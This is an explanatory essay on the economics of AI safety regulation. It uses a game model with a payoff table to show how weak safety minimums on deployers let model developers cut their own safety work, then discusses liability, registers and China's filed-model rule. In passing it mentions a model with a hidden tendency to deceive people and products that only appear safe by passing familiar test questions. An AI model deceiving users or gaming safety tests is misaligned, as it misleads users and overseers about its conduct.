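| Minimum safety required | Developer's model | Finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
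| Product: 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Product: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Product: 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer's model: 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer's model: 0.5; product: 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the last row, the regulator sets a strict minimum for both companies. The product becomes twice as safe as it was without regulation, and each company's profit rises by a third.

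The minimum of 0.49 and the pair in the last row are Laufer and colleagues' own examples; the other rows follow from the same equations. In their version of the 0.49 case, the companies also renegotiate their revenue shares after hearing about the rule. The developer then takes about 88% and makes its model almost as safe as before, but the product still ends up at 0.49 and the specialist earns nothing.

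### Why the developer does less

Without a rule, the developer knows that if it makes its model less safe, the product will also be less safe and will earn less. With a weak rule on the deployer, the product will meet the minimum safety standard whatever the developer does, so the developer can save money by leaving the safety work to the deployer. Economists call this free-riding. *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes Laufer describing such a rule as "a tool for the general provider to offload the safety burden".

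In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares regulating only the companies that deploy AI models to a gap in food safety law. If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but placed no duties on their suppliers, the suppliers could relax their own checks.

The companies could try to reach the result in the last row by themselves, with each promising to contribute 0.5. But once the developer has contributed 0.5, the specialist earns 0.25 if it keeps its promise and 0.313 if it contributes only 0.25. The developer expects the specialist to break the promise, which would leave the developer with 0.125, so it doesn't contribute 0.5 either. Legal minimums for both companies remove the temptation to break the promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

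A rule on the specialist can make the developer improve its model's safety if the rule is strict enough. When the product's safety has to reach 1, the specialist can't afford to do all the work alone, so the developer has to contribute or lose the revenue. But in this example, the developer does more than it would have done without a rule only if the minimum is above about 0.93, nearly twice the unregulated level. The specialist then makes no profit, and real specialists in that position would probably leave the market, especially small ones.

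### Which assumptions matter

The result depends heavily on the game's assumption that a unit of safety from the specialist fully replaces one from the developer. This is realistic for some problems. Ask Elly's supplier could add a filter that stops the chatbot from promising refunds, even if the developer had done nothing to prevent it. But the supplier can't retrain the model to remove a hidden tendency to deceive people. If a rule required the product to be free of that tendency, the developer would have to fix it or lose the customer. Rules on deployers are therefore more likely to lead the developer to improve the model when only the developer can fix the problem, provided that someone can test for it.

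The game also assumes that everyone can measure safety and that companies always obey the rule because the penalties are severe. In practice, a deployer might only appear to meet a minimum safety standard by passing a familiar set of test questions. The developer could then do less to make the model safe without the deployer making up the difference, and the harm could be greater than the game predicts.

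Laufer and colleagues also assume that the specialist never makes the model less safe, although fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even by accident. They leave this possibility for future research in the June 2025 version of their paper, which analyses safety and performance together.

A rule also can't backfire if the unregulated market produces no safety, because there is none to lose. Nor can it backfire if the minimum safety level it sets for the product is higher than the companies would have reached anyway, or if it applies only to the developer. California and New York mostly require what leading companies already do, but the paper's warning doesn't apply to their laws because they regulate developers.

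Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful weak minimum exists in a wide range of games with squared costs, as long as both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. They also simulated 49,686 games and found that regulation could backfire under each of three standard ways of bargaining over revenue, so the effect is unlikely to come from one odd choice of numbers. But the proof doesn't show how likely a real regulator is to choose a harmful minimum, or how much safety would fall.

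### With more specialists and developers

A developer usually has many customers, and a rule may cover only some of them. The paper's proofs cover one specialist, but its equations allow for more. Suppose ten identical specialists build on the same model, with the other numbers unchanged. Without a rule, the developer brings its model to 2.5 because it earns revenue from ten products. Each product then reaches 2.75.

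If a rule requires one of the ten products to reach a safety level of 2.7, the developer cuts its model's safety by a tenth, to 2.25. The regulated product reaches 2.7, but the other nine fall to 2.5. A weak rule for banks could therefore make products in other industries less safe. If the same rule covers all ten specialists, the developer cuts its model's safety further, to about 1.54, but every product reaches 2.7 because the specialists have to make up the difference. With a thousand specialists, a rule on one would hardly affect the developer.

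Competition between developers should discourage free-riding, because a developer can gain customers by offering a safer model. In the original example, the specialist that has to reach 0.49 earns almost nothing with a developer that ignores safety. If it could switch on the same terms to a rival whose model is already at 0.25, its profit would return to 0.188.

Deployers can reward safer models with their business only if they can switch models and tell which ones are safer. DoorDash's answers to the House committees suggest that switching is sometimes easy. Judging safety is harder, because most developers publish little about their models. Laufer and colleagues leave competition between developers for future research.

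Specialists could also pay the developer directly for more safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) sets up a game in which several competing companies use one developer's model and can make such payments. Accidents don't expose the developer to liability or hurt its reputation, so its reason to improve the model is its customers' payments. In Laufer and colleagues' game, by contrast, the companies only split revenue. A contract that required the developer to bring its model to 0.5 could solve much of the free-riding problem, but only if someone could check that the developer had complied.

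In practice, responsibility may get lost even without a weak rule. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed engineers about how they build AI systems from separate parts. Drawing on that work, Cen and colleagues explain that people may take responsibility only for the parts they control and ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. This is consistent with free-riding, but it doesn't show that regulating deployers makes developers do less.

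### How liability would change the result

If courts made developers pay for accidents, ignoring safety would be less profitable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's argument that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that doesn't have to pay for accidents is likely to spend too little on preventing them. The paper adds that product liability law is hard to apply to the developer of a defective model. A contract can divide costs between the developer and the deployer, but it does not by itself compensate an injured customer.

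The EU has moved towards holding developers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, to makers of defective components and software, as Blycha and colleagues explain.

A developer would have a stronger reason to invest in safety if it were liable for defects in the model itself than if it paid a fixed share of the damages caused by the finished product. With a fixed share and a weak rule on the specialist, the developer could still free-ride, because the specialist would bring the product to the same minimum and the expected damages would be the same whatever the developer did. Blycha and colleagues propose something similar to liability for model defects, with each company responsible for the layers of an AI system that it controls.

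### Registers and the filed-model rule

A company that registers has to tell the government which model it uses but does not have to make its product any safer, so Laufer and colleagues' result is not an argument against registers. In their game, registration leaves both minimums at zero, and the developer has no guarantee that the specialist will do its work. Hadfield likewise treats registration as infrastructure that helps governments make and apply rules, separate from the rules about how safe a model must be.

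A register might encourage developers to invest more in safety, because a developer would probably lose more sales over a flawed model if officials could quickly find and warn every company that uses it. In the game, this is like raising r, the revenue that safety brings in, which makes both companies invest more. But this is a prediction, and it depends on officials using the register.

The filed-model rule also differs from a minimum that applies only to deployers, because it determines which models a Chinese company can use for a public service. A developer that wants those customers has to file. It has to pass safety tests to complete a full filing, and local officials may then test the products built on its model. For these products, China's system is closer to the last row of the table, with requirements for both developers and deployers.

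Setting requirements for both companies doesn't guarantee a good result, because the requirements have to be strict enough to change what the companies do. If the minimum in the worked example were 0.1 for the developer's model and 0.49 for the product, the developer would do only the required 0.1 and the product would still end up at 0.49.

A Chinese company that takes an unfiled foreign model through full filing has to pass the tests without the developer's help. This looks like the case the paper warns about, but the paper's proofs assume that the developer gets some of the revenue from the company's product. The developer of a free open-weight model may get none, in which case a rule on the Chinese company gives the developer no financial reason to do more or less on safety.

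The EU's rules on high-risk products may be closer to the situation the paper warns about. From December 2027, the maker of a hiring tool will have to manage the tool's risks, while the developer of an ordinary general-purpose model mainly has to provide documentation. Whether this backfires will depend partly on how strict the unfinished technical standards turn out to be. Laufer writes that the game does not measure any existing law's effects, but wants EU regulators to consider how requirements for one group of companies will affect the others.

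### Did Chinese companies stop using Llama?

In February 2024 Geopolitechs predicted that the filed-model rule, if enforced, would hurt start-ups using Llama 2. Registrations have grown since then, which shows that many companies now use filed models but doesn't show that any switched from Llama. The totals would leave out companies that kept using Llama, because only products that call a filed model qualify for registration.

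App stores can keep foreign models out of public products, but they removed ChatGPT apps in July 2023, seven months before the filed-model rule.

Chinese developers kept working with Llama after the rule appeared. Alibaba Cloud's *Llama3-8B大模型微调训练* is a guide to fine-tuning Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, two months after the rule. So a major Chinese cloud company was still helping customers adapt a foreign model. This doesn't show that anyone broke the rule, because it exempted research and internal use.

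Trivium China suspected that some registered models are lightly fine-tuned copies of Llama. If so, officials accepted some services built on a foreign model, and the rule was less of a barrier than Geopolitechs expected.

Even a clear move from Llama to Chinese models could have had other causes. The surge in new products that Qian linked to DeepSeek's R1 came more than a year after the rule, so companies may have preferred a better free model. Airbnb and DoorDash also adopted Chinese models, although no Chinese filing rule governs which models they use for American customers.

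Chinese officials could judge better than outsiders whether the rule or better Chinese models explain any fall in Llama's share. Because the rule exempts internal use, they could compare public services with companies' internal projects. If Llama's share fell sharply in public services after February 2024 but much less in internal projects, the rule would be the likely cause. If it fell equally in both, better Chinese models would be a more likely explanation. Officials already have records of public services, but they would need to survey companies about their internal projects.

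### Did developers file to win business customers?

Developers have a commercial reason to file, because products that call a filed model can usually use the lighter registration procedure. Some customers probably ask for proof of filing before they sign a contract.

It is harder to show that this is why developers filed. Many developers that sell access through an API had legal reasons to file anyway, and some could claim local subsidies. The register doesn't record whether a developer filed for its own chatbot, for its customers or for the subsidy.

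The most convincing cases would be developers that had no public product of their own and received no subsidy, but filed after customers asked for a filing number. Contracts and emails from before the filing could show that customers had asked. A survey of developers would be easier, though companies might prefer to say they filed out of concern for safety.

Even if customers did persuade developers to file, that would not prove that the models became safer. Better evidence comes from the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed, who said that officials can require repeated fine-tuning during filing. This suggests that filing changes how some models behave, at least on the political and other content that officials test. It is much weaker evidence about dangers such as help with biological weapons, which the required test questions don't specifically cover. Pressure from customers gives a developer a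 reason to pass the official tests, but not necessarily to fix problems that the tests leave out.
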